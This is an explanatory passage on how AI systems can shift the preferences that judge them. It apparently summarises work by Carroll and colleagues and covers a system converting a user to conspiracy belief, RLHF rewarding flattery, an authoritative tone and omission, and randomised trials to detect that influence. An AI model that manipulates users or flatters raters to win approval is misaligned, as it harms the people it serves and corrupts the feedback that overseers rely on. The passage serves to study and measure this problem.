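The main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies, he rates further conspiracy content at +100. If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, three steps add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. If only his final view counts, a single step is enough, because Bob approves of the conversion once it has happened.

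Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Preferences that judge the system's actions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections and permits any change the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in those preferences, or leave the person unhappy later |
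| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them, and can still produce unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| The person's at each moment, with no planning ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
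| A single set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct, and may still move people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | May also permit nothing except inaction |

Using people's initial preferences can go wrong, even though it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. Periodically retraining the reward model may not free someone from lock-in either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer first asks about his preferences, the system keeps him that way, and he gives the same answer when asked again.

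In their analysis, ordinary RLHF for language models comes closest to two rows of the table. It optimises only the current response, using the judgement a rater forms after reading it. It therefore rewards the policy for gaining the rater's approval by any means that work within one answer, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out.

In the two-output example, people's final preferences can't be used to choose between the outcomes, because people end up scoring whichever output takes over at 1. Initial preferences favour A, but only by 0.52 to 0.48, which is a weak reason to remove B entirely. If any change must be acceptable under every preference people could come to have, the supply has to stay as it is, since more of either output is worse for someone who values only the other.

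Adding a variable for values doesn't settle which values should count. Carroll and colleagues show that Bob's conversion can seem desirable when the same numbers are given a different story. They doubt that any one objective suits every case, but point out that people often help others whose preferences are changing. Their examples are also deliberately difficult, and a maths tutor that judged its work by what pupils wanted at the start of the year would rarely face the poet's problem.

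### Reference data, unexposed raters and randomised exposure

A developer worried about drifting preferences could try to keep some data that the model hasn't influenced. Reference data serve this purpose for the policy, but a fixed collection preserves its creators' tastes from the time they made it. A newer collection may already reflect the model's influence, since people increasingly write with the help of language models. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reference distribution never changes.

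The counterpart for reward models is to keep old comparisons. Pooling all rounds worked best when raters' standards were fixed, but when standards move, it mixes answers to what are in effect different questions. In the two-output example, people who compare A with B directly prefer A 51% of the time before the first round and 41% after it. A reward model fitted equally to both sets would predict 46%, which is wrong at both times.

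Another option is to collect comparisons from people who haven't used the model. Their judgements would approximate the preferences people would have had without it, the fourth row of the table, and so have the same drawback. If a language model has taught its users to notice errors, raters who haven't used it will miss those errors. Such raters are also hard to find when a product is widely used, and they may differ from users in age, work or attitude to technology. A difference between the two groups' judgements would then be weak evidence of the model's influence. People who never use the product may also be influenced by it, because they read text that others wrote with it.

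Randomised exposure deals with the differences between groups. The developer would randomly assign recruits to use the new model, an older one or none for several weeks, then have them all judge the same outputs without knowing their source. Ordinary changes of mind and inconsistent answers would affect all groups alike, so a systematic difference between the groups' judgements would show the model's influence.

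The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. With one comparison per person, a trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 51% to 41%, and about 39,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point. Small shifts matter because they can add up over many rounds of retraining. Asking each person for more comparisons would reduce the number of people needed, but only up to a point, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

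A trial of a few weeks can also miss slow changes, and it will underestimate the effect if the unexposed group picks up new tastes from the exposed group. Assigning whole schools or workplaces to each group would reduce this spillover, but the trial would need many of them.

If the groups do differ, the developer still has to decide which to follow. For factual questions, the developer can plant errors in a set of answers and compare how many each group finds. The model has probably improved the exposed group's judgement if that group finds more, and harmed it if it finds fewer. Questions of tone, politics or morality have no answer key. For these, the developer could tell participants how their judgements had shifted and ask whether they stand by the change and why. This would help identify changes that people reject once they know about them, but it wouldn't help with Bob, who would say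 he was glad of the change.
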